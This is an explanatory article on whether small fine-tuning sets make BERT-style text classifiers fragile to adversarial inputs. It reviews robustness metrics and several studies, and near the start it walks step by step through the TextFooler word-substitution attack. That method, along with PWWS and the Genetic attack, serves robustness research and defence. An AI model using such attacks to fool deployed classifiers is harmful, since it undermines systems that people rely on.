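# Why fine-tuning large language models on small datasets makes them fragile to adversarial inputs

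## What is fine-tuning, and what makes an input adversarial?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pre-trained language model on data for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It lets a developer build a classifier with a few thousand labelled examples, or even a few hundred, when it would otherwise need far more. These classifiers score well on ordinary test data, but many fail when someone replaces a few words with synonyms. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually without changing its meaning, to make the model err. People often blame these failures on the small size of the fine-tuning set.

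### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT, a Google model used in many robustness experiments, follows the usual sequence. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, masked most of these, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence had followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels, so the corpus can be very large. The network learns representations, vectors of internal activations that encode an input, which are useful for many other tasks.

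To make a classifier, Devlin and colleagues put a special marker at the front of every input and use the network's final vector for that marker, C, as a summary of the whole text. In BERT-base, the smaller version, C has 768 entries. They add one new layer, a matrix W with a row of 768 weights for each label, and compute the label probabilities as softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. For two labels the new layer has only 1,536 weights, but training on the labelled examples also adjusts the 110 million pre-trained parameters. This is called full fine-tuning because every parameter of the model can change. Training was brief, with three passes over the data for GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks.

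The smallest GLUE training set that BERT's developers used has 2,500 examples, or about 44,000 adjustable parameters per example for the 110-million-parameter version of the model. The largest has 392,000 examples. Fine-tuning the 340-million-parameter version was sometimes unstable on the small sets, so they repeated it from several random starts and kept the best run.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds only a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small new layers, called adapters, into a frozen BERT. Each adapter projects the activations into fewer dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands them again and adds the result to its input. Its weights start close to zero, so at first it passes activations through almost unchanged and training begins from the pre-trained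 network's behaviour. Adapters added parameters equal to 3.6% of the original model per task and scored 80.0 on GLUE, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning.

LoRA, the low-rank method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, adds no layers. It leaves a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it, so that an input x to that layer produces

h = W₀x + BAx,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. If W₀ is 768 by 768 and r is 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. On RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters where full fine-tuning trains 125 million, and the average GLUE score was slightly higher (87.2 against 86.4). Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, describe parameter-efficient methods as the de facto way to adapt large language models. Whether low-rank updates also keep a model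 robust is a useful test of the small-data explanation, since they cut the number of adjustable parameters so sharply.

### A word-substitution attack, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. The attacker submits text and reads off the label probabilities. One of the film reviews in their data runs: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose that a classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95. (The probabilities here are illustrative; the sentence and the substitutions come from Jin and colleagues.)

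1. **Rank the words.** The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "negative" drops. If deleting "contrived" brings it down to 0.70, the importance of that word is 0.25; "totally" might score 0.10 and "situations" 0.06. Where a deletion flips the label by itself, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the wrong label. Function words such as "the" drop out of the ranking.

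2. **List synonyms.** For the top word the attacker looks up as many as 50 neighbours in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Candidates must be the same part of speech as the original. A separate sentence encoder then compares the whole altered sentence with the source and rejects candidates that shift the meaning too far.

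3. **Substitute until the label flips.** If any candidate flips the label, the attacker takes the one that stays closest in meaning and stops. If none does, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers "negative" the most and moves on to the next word. "Engineered" for "contrived" might lower the probability to 0.74, "fully" for "totally" to 0.58, and "circumstances" for "situations" to 0.46. The verdict is now "positive".

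Three of twelve words have changed, but a human reader would still read the sentence as a complaint. The classifier that misclassified this example was an LSTM, an older type of network without BERT's pre-training, but BERT does not do much better. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on about 9,000 of these short reviews. TextFooler cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by altering 16.7% of the words, using an average of 166 queries per review.

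Not every such success is fair. Human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, so in some reviews the sentiment had become unclear or had changed. Jin and colleagues also report plainly wrong substitutions, such as "testify" for "show" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Accuracy figures after an attack therefore make models look somewhat more fragile than they are, though hardly by enough to explain a fall of 75 points.

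Two other attacks recur in the literature. One is PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word, it finds the synonym in WordNet, a lexical database, that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It then ranks the words by that reduction, weighted by how much the probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. A word ranks high if the model relies on it and a damaging synonym exists, whereas TextFooler ranks words by reliance alone. In one review, changing only "funny" to "laughable" moved an LSTM classifier from 97% confidence in "positive" to 75% in "negative".

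*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes the Genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text. In each round, the attack favours the versions for which the classifier gives the wrong label the highest probability, mixes pairs of them word by word, and substitutes one more synonym in each resulting version. In one film review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. Keeping a population helps because some substitutions work only in combination. Against the same LSTM classifier, the full search succeeded on 97% of reviews, while a greedy version succeeded on 52%.

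These two attacks also work on fine-tuned BERT. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) report that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning kept 38.1% accuracy under the Genetic attack and 40.7% under PWWS on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. Jin and colleagues' BERT kept 13.6% on IMDB under TextFooler. The two groups trained and attacked their models separately, so the gap does not show which attack is stronger, and it is risky to compare robustness figures across papers.

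### Random corruption and shifted embeddings

Random corruption, meaning typos, deletions or word swaps made without regard to the model's weaknesses, does far less damage than a search for those weaknesses. When Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random but kept the rest of TextFooler the same, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. This test falls between random corruption and a full attack, because the synonyms were still chosen to mislead the model. Ren and colleagues picked both the words and their synonyms at random. Replacing 22% of the words this way reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 45.4%, while PWWS reduced it to 5.5% by replacing fewer than 4%.

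The difference has a geometric side, which Cohen and colleagues set out. Let L be the model's loss (its error on the correct label), x the input as a vector, g the gradient of L at x, and δ a small change. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩.

In a space of many dimensions, a random δ is nearly perpendicular to g, so the last term averages out to about zero. An attacker instead chooses δ to point along g. If each coordinate of x may move by at most ε, the worst choice moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so all the contributions add up. If each coordinate moved by ε in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel. For 768 coordinates with gradients of equal size, the worst case is about 28 times (the square root of 768) as large as the typical effect of random directions. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise even if a small step in certain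 directions sharply raises its loss.

This calculation assumes that the input varies continuously, but text does not, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "contrived" to "engineered". However, a language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, before any other processing, and researchers can perturb that vector directly. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) does this during training. It searches within a tiny distance of each embedding for the shift that most changes the model's output, and penalises that change. Like TextFooler's perturbations, this shift is a worst case, but an attacker usually could not type it, because the shifted vector seldom matches a real word. A synonym can also lie well outside the tiny neighbourhood that the training covered. Resistance to shifted embeddings therefore does not prove resistance to word substitution, and experiments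 have to test the two separately.

### Three measures that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. The attack success rate considers only the inputs that the model first got right, and gives the share of these that the attack turns into errors. If inputs that the model already gets wrong simply stay wrong, then

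accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly and an attack flips 45 of those, while model B classifies 70 correctly and the attack flips 28. The attack has a lower success rate against B (40% versus 50%), but A still classifies more inputs correctly under attack (45 versus 42). An operator who needs correct answers under attack would therefore choose A, while someone studying how training affects vulnerability would compare success rates and favour B.

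In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 600 examples to detect gender bias in text. They first trained some of the models on 12,000 examples of another kind of biased text. For GPT-2-medium, which has 345 million parameters, this extra stage raised the attack success rate and very slightly raised the accuracy under attack.

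| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-2-medium, 600 examples only | 74.3% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-2-medium, extra stage first | 80.6% | 49.1% | 41.0% |

The choice of measure matters especially for research on small datasets, because a smaller training set usually lowers clean accuracy too. If clean accuracy drops from 90% to 80% and the attack success rate stays at 50%, accuracy under attack drops from 45% to 40% even though the model is no easier to fool. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only correctly classified inputs to keep this effect out of their results. Success rates can still be misleading, because a weak model may be right only on the easy inputs, which may also be the hardest to attack successfully. When a study reports clean accuracy and one of the other two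 measures, readers can check how much of a drop in accuracy under attack comes from lower clean accuracy.

### The explanation in two links

The explanation for fragility after fine-tuning on little data is a chain with two links:

- Small data causes the model to overfit, that is, to fit peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new inputs, or to lose general features that it learned in pre-training.
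- The overfitting, or the loss of features, makes the model fragile to adversarial inputs.

In the classic account of how scarce data leads to overfitting, Jiang and colleagues argue that because the task offers few examples and the pre-trained model is extremely complex, aggressive fine-tuning fits the model too closely to those examples. Their claim covers ordinary unseen data but not attacks. Dong and colleagues connect overfitting to attacks, arguing that a fine-tuned model tends to overfit a small dataset and drift from its pre-trained knowledge, losing linguistic features that would have helped it withstand an attack. Cohen and colleagues likewise hold that models trained on small datasets overfit and have seen too little variety to cope with altered text.

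Each link needs its own evidence. To test whether small data causes overfitting or forgetting, an experimenter can fine-tune the same model on subsets of different sizes and measure the gap between training and test performance, or what the representations still contain, without attacking the model. To test whether overfitting or forgetting causes fragility, they should hold the amount of data fixed, vary how far the model overfits or forgets, and then attack it. One proposal is that overfitting causes fragility by making the model less smooth, so that a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

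A study that finds small-data models easier to attack does not prove the causal chain, because scarce data could make them fragile in some other way. Low accuracy under attack on one small dataset is even weaker evidence, because models fine-tuned on large datasets can also fail. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on 560,000 Yelp reviews, about sixty times as many examples as in their short-review set, and the TextFooler attack reduced its accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6%.

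## Does a smaller fine-tuning set make a model more fragile?

A smaller fine-tuning set usually lowers accuracy on both altered and unaltered inputs, so experimenters have to separate the two effects to learn whether scarce data makes a model fragile. In the experiments that come closest to doing this, data size has a smaller and less consistent effect on fragility than the usual explanation suggests.

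### Accuracy on altered text falls with the training set

Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned models on progressively smaller subsets of Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank that a classifier must sort into 77 intents. They trained the models on clean questions and tested them on questions in which neighbouring words had been swapped, so that "my card" became "card my". They used three parameter-efficient methods: adapters, LoRA and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (the constants that a network adds within its layers). Accuracy on the swapped text dropped markedly for all three, in some cases by more than half with fewer than 1,000 training examples. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that such models are vulnerable to realistic noise when data is scarce.

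With 77 intents, however, 1,000 examples is only about 13 per class, and 500 is six or seven. A classifier that has seen so few examples of each intent will do badly on any question, garbled or not. Cohen and colleagues also measured accuracy on clean test questions, using BERT-base and averaging over five random seeds:

| Share of training data | Adapter, Banking77 | BitFit, Banking77 | LoRA, Banking77 | LoRA, IMDB |
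|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| 10% (about 1,000 Banking77 examples) | 78.3% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 58.7% | 44.3% | 36.3% | 84.6% |

At 5% of the data, LoRA had lost 60% of its full-data accuracy on clean questions, and BitFit had lost 51%. We would therefore expect roughly the same fall of more than half on swapped text even if word swaps hurt the small-data models no more than the others. For example, if word swaps made a model lose one in ten of its correct answers at every dataset size, LoRA's accuracy on swapped text would still fall from 82.4% with all the data to 32.7% with 5% of it. The comparison is rough, because the caption of the word-swap curve does not name the model used, but the drop in clean accuracy could account for most of the fall.

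IMDB would make a better test bed. It has two classes instead of 77, and LoRA's clean accuracy fell by less than four points over the same range of shares. If accuracy on altered reviews fell much further, low clean accuracy could not explain the drop. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison between clean and altered inputs. They used LoRA to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3, a newer relative of BERT, on 1,000 examples from BLESS, where the task is to name the semantic relation between two words. The model classified 89.8% of clean pairs correctly but only 56.8% after a swap of two characters. Without a second model trained on more pairs, we cannot tell whether the small training set caused the drop.

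Models fine-tuned on smaller sets also received less training. Cohen and colleagues trained for 13 to 23 epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 32. That comes to between 4,000 and 7,200 weight updates on the full Banking77 set of about 10,000 questions, and between 200 and 370 on 500 questions. Even if the smallest set had 23 epochs and the full set had 13, the small-data models received about one-eleventh as many updates. Some of them may have been undertrained rather than overfitted. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of model do badly on new questions. Accuracy on the training questions would distinguish them, because it is low in an undertrained model and high in an overfitted one.

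Finally, the word swaps were random corruption, so the Banking77 curve is at most indirect evidence about adversarial inputs.

### Measuring the drop relative to clean accuracy

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested models that write computer programs. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided the accuracy lost on altered inputs by the clean accuracy. This relative drop corresponds to the attack success rate, but it also applies to random alterations. They started from 30,087 programming instructions with model answers and altered the wording of 60% of the instructions with typos, synonyms, changes of tense or translation into another language and back. They then fine-tuned models of one to seven billion parameters on a quarter, a half, one, two and three times that number of examples. They tested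 the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, in its original wording and in an altered version, and counted a solution as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests.

Training on the two smaller sets lowered clean accuracy by 15–25% on average and raised the relative drop by 20–40%. Doubling the original set reduced the relative drop by 25–35% for four of the six models, with little change in clean accuracy. Tripling it brought most models no further gain, and a few got slightly worse. The exception was CodeGen-2B, for which the relative drop kept falling. (Two of the six "models" were the same seven-billion-parameter network, CodeLlama, at different numerical precision.)

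These results are better evidence than the Banking77 curve that more data can help robustness, since the measure already accounts for clean accuracy. But most of the training examples contained the same kinds of alteration as the test, so larger sets also gave the model more exposure to noisy instructions. Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the small sets to insufficient exposure to diverse perturbations. Fine-tuning on clean text provides no such exposure, whatever the size of the dataset. Training again ran for a fixed number of epochs, usually two, so a quarter of the data also meant a quarter of the updates. A quarter of the set is still about 7,500 examples, far more than the few hundred examples that people mean by a small dataset.

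Another result from the same study does not fit well with the explanation that fine-tuning damages a model that was robust to begin with. Before any fine-tuning, the six models lost an average of 78.2% of their clean accuracy when the wording of the problems changed. After fine-tuning on the unaltered version of the 30,087 examples, they lost only 12.8%. StarCoderBase-3B went from a relative drop of 84.7% to one of 6.7%. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore made these models much more robust. If this is the general pattern for code models, a small fine-tuning set may leave a model fragile because it has not changed the model enough. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because the code models had to learn to follow instructions, which a film-review classifier does not.

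The size effects may also be less precise than they look. Liu and colleagues used 161 HumanEval problems, and a model that solves 20% of them solves about 32, so a change of a few percentage points in the relative drop amounts to one or two problems.

### Few-shot classifiers on adversarial text

Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues come closer to testing the small-data explanation in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023). They trained models on clean text, varied the number of examples while keeping the number of updates constant, and tested on text that attackers had altered to fool language models.

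In few-shot learning, a model gets only a handful of labelled examples per class. Nookala and colleagues varied this number from 16 to 256 while fine-tuning with LM-BFF, which turns classification into filling in a blank. For a film review, LM-BFF appends "It was" and a blank, and the model learns to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". LM-BFF also places a similar labelled example from each class next to the input. The model needs no new classification layer because it already learned to fill in blanks during pre-training. Every run took 1,000 training steps, and each result is a mean over five random samples of training examples.

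The altered texts came from AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of GLUE built with 14 attack methods, which include having people write examples. Human judges checked the examples because, in some cases, as many as 90% of the automatically generated ones were invalid. The size experiment covered SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The relative drops below are calculated from the mean accuracies.

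| Examples per class | SST-2 clean | SST-2 adversarial | SST-2 relative drop | MNLI clean | MNLI adversarial | MNLI relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6% | 56.5% | 39.0% | 69.1% | 49.1% | 28.9% |
| 32 | 93.2% | 55.3% | 40.7% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 33.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 54.1% | 42.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 38.6% |
| 128 | 94.2% | 58.8% | 37.6% | 80.8% | 51.7% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 94.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% | 83.2% | 53.6% | 35.6% |

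The SST-2 results are the clearest evidence here that data size matters in its own right. Accuracy on adversarial text was nine points higher with 256 examples per class than with 64, while clean accuracy barely changed. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.9 and 2.9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But adversarial accuracy did not improve between 16 and 64 examples. It fell by a couple of points, well within the noise at 16 examples, where the standard deviation was 5.0.

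On MNLI, the two measures of robustness give opposite results. Accuracy on adversarial text rose by 4.5 points from the smallest training set to the largest, but clean accuracy rose by 14, so the relative drop in accuracy grew from 28.9% to 35.6%. Nookala and colleagues write that the relative drop shrinks slightly with more examples on both tasks. Their accuracies support this for SST-2 from 128 examples upwards, but on MNLI the smallest training set gave the smallest relative drop.

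The SST-2 result is more surprising because all the models were trained for the same number of steps. With 1,000 steps and batches of eight, a model is trained on each sentence about 250 times if the training set has 32 sentences (16 per class), and about 16 times if it has 512. If repeated training on a tiny set did the damage the explanation predicts, the models trained on 32 sentences should have been by far the worst. They still classified 92.6% of clean sentences correctly, and they did no worse on adversarial text than models trained on four times as many sentences.

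Nookala and colleagues also compared few-shot models with models trained on all the labelled data for six GLUE tasks, and which group looks more robust again depends on the measure. Ordinary fine-tuning with a new classification layer and 64 examples per class gave average accuracies of 66.2% on clean text and 50.9% on adversarial text. Training on the full data gave 91.7% and 59.3%. The small-data models thus lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy (23.1% against 35.3%) but were less accurate under attack. Much of their apparent robustness comes from weak performance on clean text. On RTE, a two-way task of the same kind as MNLI, their accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 53.3%, but random guessing would score about 50%, so it had little room to fall. On SST-2, where the same method reached 85.6% on clean text, the small-data models lost a larger share than the full-data models, about 34%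 against 30%. Dividing by clean accuracy therefore corrects for one bias but can introduce another when clean accuracy is close to guessing.

Other choices mattered at least as much as the number of examples. With 64 examples per class, LM-BFF had an average relative drop of 36.9%. The drop was 27.2% for PET, which trains four models with differently worded blanks and combines their predictions, but part of the difference may come from PET's shorter training (250 steps instead of 1,000). The choice of pre-trained network made a bigger difference. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have similar numbers of parameters and had the same number of training examples, but BERT-large scored 29.9% on adversarial SST-2 sentences and RoBERTa-large scored 58.8%. Within the ALBERT family, accuracy on the same sentences rose from 34.2% for the smallest version (12 million parameters) to 54.1% for the largest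 (235 million). The models with more parameters per training example were more robust, which is hard to explain if fragility comes simply from training too large a model on too little data.

AdvGLUE is seriously limited for this purpose because it is a fixed set of texts, and no attacker searched for the weaknesses of the particular models that Nookala and colleagues trained. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020), a study of adversarial training, researchers attacked a fine-tuned BERT and a fine-tuned RoBERTa and saved the successful adversarial texts as a fixed test set. They then fine-tuned the same networks again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new models did significantly better on the saved texts, though nothing in their training should have made them more robust. Adversarial texts are partly tailored to the model they were made to attack. On a fixed set,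 some of the variation between training sizes may therefore reflect how closely each model happens to resemble the attackers' original targets.

### The contents of the training set

In *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, Dang, Le and Le (2024) attacked each model separately, but they studied properties of the training data other than its size. They computed 13 features of each training set, fine-tuned a model on it, attacked the model and recorded the attack success rate. The training sets came from nine collections, including Banking77, news articles and product reviews. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the attack success rate from the 13 features alone. For BERT, the random forest accounted for about 90% of the variance in attack success on data similar to what it had been trained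 on and about 89% on less similar data. For RoBERTa, the figures were 97% and 90%.

The number of training examples is not among the 13 features. They include the number of classes, the number of distinct tokens, the length of the texts, how well the classes separate and how the texts cluster once a model has converted them to embeddings (vectors). Four features correlated clearly with the attack success rate: the number of classes, the number of distinct tokens, and two measures of how far apart groups of texts lie compared with the spread inside each group. Dang and colleagues also found that models were more robust when their training data had denser embeddings.

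Size may still matter, because a small sample of a dataset usually has fewer distinct tokens than the whole, and size could affect robustness through the properties that the predictor uses. The datasets also differ in many ways at once, and we can't tell from a good prediction which property causes the fragility. But the results suggest that two training sets of equal size can produce models of very different robustness. An experiment that tests the effect of size by comparing different datasets will mix that effect with the effects of their other differences. Comparing subsets of a single dataset avoids most of this problem.

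Adding transformed copies of the training texts to a small dataset does not necessarily make a model more robust either. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) trained models on 10 examples per class, with or without such copies, and ran three attacks on each of 11 models. For sentiment classifiers, the extra texts raised accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 5% but did not improve robustness to the attacks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness had a correlation of −0.28, which is too weak in so small a group of models to establish that one falls as the other rises. Topic classifiers did become more robust. If overfitting were the main cause of both poor generalisation and fragility, one would expect the sentiment classifiers to have become more robust too.

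Results for image classifiers give some idea of how much the amount of data alone might matter. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. These figures are only a loose guide to text classifiers, because they concern the training data of image models generally, not the size of a fine-tuning set.

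### How to isolate the effect of data size

None of these experiments varied only the number of examples and then generated new attacks against each model. Cohen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used random corruption, Nookala and colleagues used a fixed set of adversarial texts, and Dang and colleagues studied other properties of the data. A decisive experiment would draw nested subsets from one dataset, keep class proportions constant, and fine-tune the same pre-trained network on each subset with the same method.

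**Equal update steps.** All models should receive the same number of updates. Ten passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 3,130 updates, and a model trained on 500 examples would need 200 passes to match that. That much repetition may cause overfitting, so the experimenter should also train the small-data models for only ten passes. If they are fragile after 200 passes but not after ten, the repetition is causing the fragility, and stopping earlier would avoid it. If the ten-pass models do badly even on their training examples, they have not learned the task yet.

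**Equal clean accuracy.** The easiest way to equalise clean accuracy is to choose a task on which it levels off early, as it did for SST-2. Stopping the large-data model's training as soon as it matches the small-data model would also work, but the two would then differ in their number of updates. On harder tasks, it is better to attack only the test inputs that every model classifies correctly. The models are then compared on equally easy inputs, which they would not be if each were attacked on all the inputs it classified correctly.

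The experimenter should use several seeds and vary the choice of examples separately from the random start of training, because both can affect the result. With 16 examples per class, Nookala and colleagues found a spread of 5.0 points, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points on a mean of five runs. Detecting an effect of two or three points at that size would take many more runs.

The attack should be adaptive, meaning that the attacker searches for each model's weaknesses from scratch, with the same query limit and the same rules about which substitutions preserve meaning. Models should also be tested with more than one attack, because the results can differ. When Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on a related dataset before their gender-bias task, clean accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.8%. The success rate of A2T, a word-substitution attack, also rose, from 25.4% to 33.0%, but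 that of TextFooler, another such attack, fell from 66.7% to 64.1%. A study using only A2T would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only TextFooler. It also helps to record the number of queries and the share of words changed, as *SemRoDe* (2024), a study of defences against word-level attacks, did. These figures can show that some models took more effort to fool, even when an attack defeats nearly all of them.

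If attacks on the shared inputs still succeeded more often as the subsets shrank, scarce data would affect fragility beyond its effect on clean accuracy and training length. The experimenter would then have to find out whether overfitting, forgetting or something else was the cause.

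## Are too many parameters for too few examples the cause?

Fine-tuning BERT-base on 1,000 examples adjusts 110,000 parameters for every example. The capacity argument starts from this mismatch. A huge number of parameter settings label all 1,000 training examples correctly, and most of those settings supposedly behave badly on other inputs. Because the good and bad settings fit the labels equally well, training will probably end at a setting that gives erratic answers on inputs close to the training examples, which an attacker can exploit. Jiang and colleagues base their account of overfitting on the same mismatch.

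A linear classifier shows how having too many parameters for too few examples could make a model fragile. Suppose it has 10,000 weights w and predicts the positive class when the score ⟨w, x⟩ for an input x is above zero. With 100 training examples, the training inputs span at most 100 dimensions, which leaves at least 9,900 in which we can pick a vector v perpendicular to every training input. Replacing w with w + v changes none of the training scores, because ⟨v, x⟩ is zero for all of those inputs. But if an attacker shifts an input by δ in the direction of v, the score moves by an extra ⟨v, δ⟩, which we can make as large as we like by choosing a longer v.

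However, bad settings can exist without training ever reaching them. For this classifier, gradient descent changes w only by adding multiples of the training inputs. It never adds any of v, so the weights keep their initial values in those 9,900 dimensions. Deep networks are not linear, so this is not guaranteed for them, but the example shows that we can't tell which setting training will reach just by counting the settings that fit the data.

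The argument also runs together two complaints, too few examples and too many parameters. In theory they have quite different effects.

### Too few examples can make an accurate classifier fragile

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a problem simple enough to work through by hand. Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each input is a vector of d numbers, equal to yθ plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner has to estimate the vector θ from n labelled examples.

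For example, if d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, and σ = 5, then the class means are +1 and −1 in each coordinate. A single coordinate reveals very little about the class because the noise is much larger than the distance of 2 between the means, but all 10,000 together give strong evidence. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.3.

The learner uses an averaging classifier. It multiplies each training input by its label, so that all of them become noisy copies of θ, and takes the mean as its weights:

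w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

It then predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. With a single training example, the calculation for a new positive-class input is as follows.

1. Each weight equals 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The squared weights sum to about 10,000 × (1 + 25) = 260,000, so the length of w is about 510.
2. The average score is the sum of the weights, about 10,000. Noise in the new input spreads the scores around this average with a standard deviation of 5 × 510, or 2,550. A score of zero is 3.9 standard deviations below the average, so the classifier gets more than 99.9% of clean inputs right.
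3. The attacker lowers each coordinate that has a positive weight by 0.3 and raises each coordinate that has a negative weight by 0.3. Every one of these moves reduces the score, by 0.3 times the absolute value of the weight. The absolute values average about 4.07, so the attack subtracts 0.3 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 12,200.
4. The average score under attack is therefore about −2,200. Only about one input in five still has a positive score.

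With 25 examples, averaging shrinks the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The length of w falls to about 141 and the standard deviation of the score to about 710. The absolute weights average 1.17, so the attack subtracts only 3,500. This leaves an average score of 6,500, more than nine standard deviations above zero.

| Training examples | Noise in each weight | Standard deviation of score | Attack subtracts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
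|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2,550 | 12,200 | above 99.9% | about 20% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1,840 | 8,800 | nearly 100% | about 74% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1,350 | 6,500 | nearly 100% | above 99% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 710 | 3,500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A model can thus become fragile before it loses any noticeable clean accuracy, and a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would see no reason to collect a second example. On an ordinary input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel because the noise in the input is unrelated to the noise in the training example. But an attacker lines up every change with the weights, including their errors, so nothing cancels. The same attack would subtract only 3,000 if the weights were perfectly estimated, so about three quarters of its effect comes from the errors.

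This classifier overfits, but the overfitting is visible only under attack. Its score on its own training example is about 260,000, more than twenty times what the attacker can subtract, so it withstands the attack on that example, but it fails on most others. Nookala and colleagues' film-review results show a similar pattern from 64 examples per class upwards, where more data helped mainly on adversarial text.

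Schmidt and colleagues also proved a general version. If the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for a clean error of at most 1%. But the number of examples needed for low error under an attack of size ε grows roughly as ε²√d. When θ is random, no learning algorithm can do much better, however many parameters its model has. The proof uses the learner's best estimate of θ. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look identical given what the learner knows, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

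The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand an attack. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any shift smaller than 1. Rounding does not help against word substitution, because the attacker replaces one valid word with another.

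Experiments on images agree with the theory. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested, class-balanced subsets of three image collections, using adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. On a large set of photographed house numbers, accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network correctly classified nearly all its training images even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It correctly classified about 87% of clean test images.

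*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), however, reports that a larger training set can raise the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, lower it, or lower it at first and then raise it as the set grows.

A more important difference from the Gaussian problem is that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a text classifier fragile when data is plentiful. With enough examples, the averaging classifier becomes robust without ever seeing an attacked input, because its weights approach θ and the classifier with weights θ is robust. Yet TextFooler defeated BERT even after Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 560,000 reviews. Estimation error from a small sample can hardly explain that. The Gaussian problem shows that scarce data can make a classifier fragile, but text classifiers must also have some other weakness.

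### Prior knowledge can replace examples

The Gaussian calculation assumes a learner with no prior knowledge, but a pre-trained model has some. Suppose the learner knew in advance that all 10,000 coordinates of θ were equal in size and sign. It would only have to learn the sign, and one example would almost certainly be enough. Its weights would then all be equal, and the attack would lower the average score from 10,000 to 7,000, with a standard deviation of only 500. Accuracy under attack after one example would be close to 100% instead of 20%.

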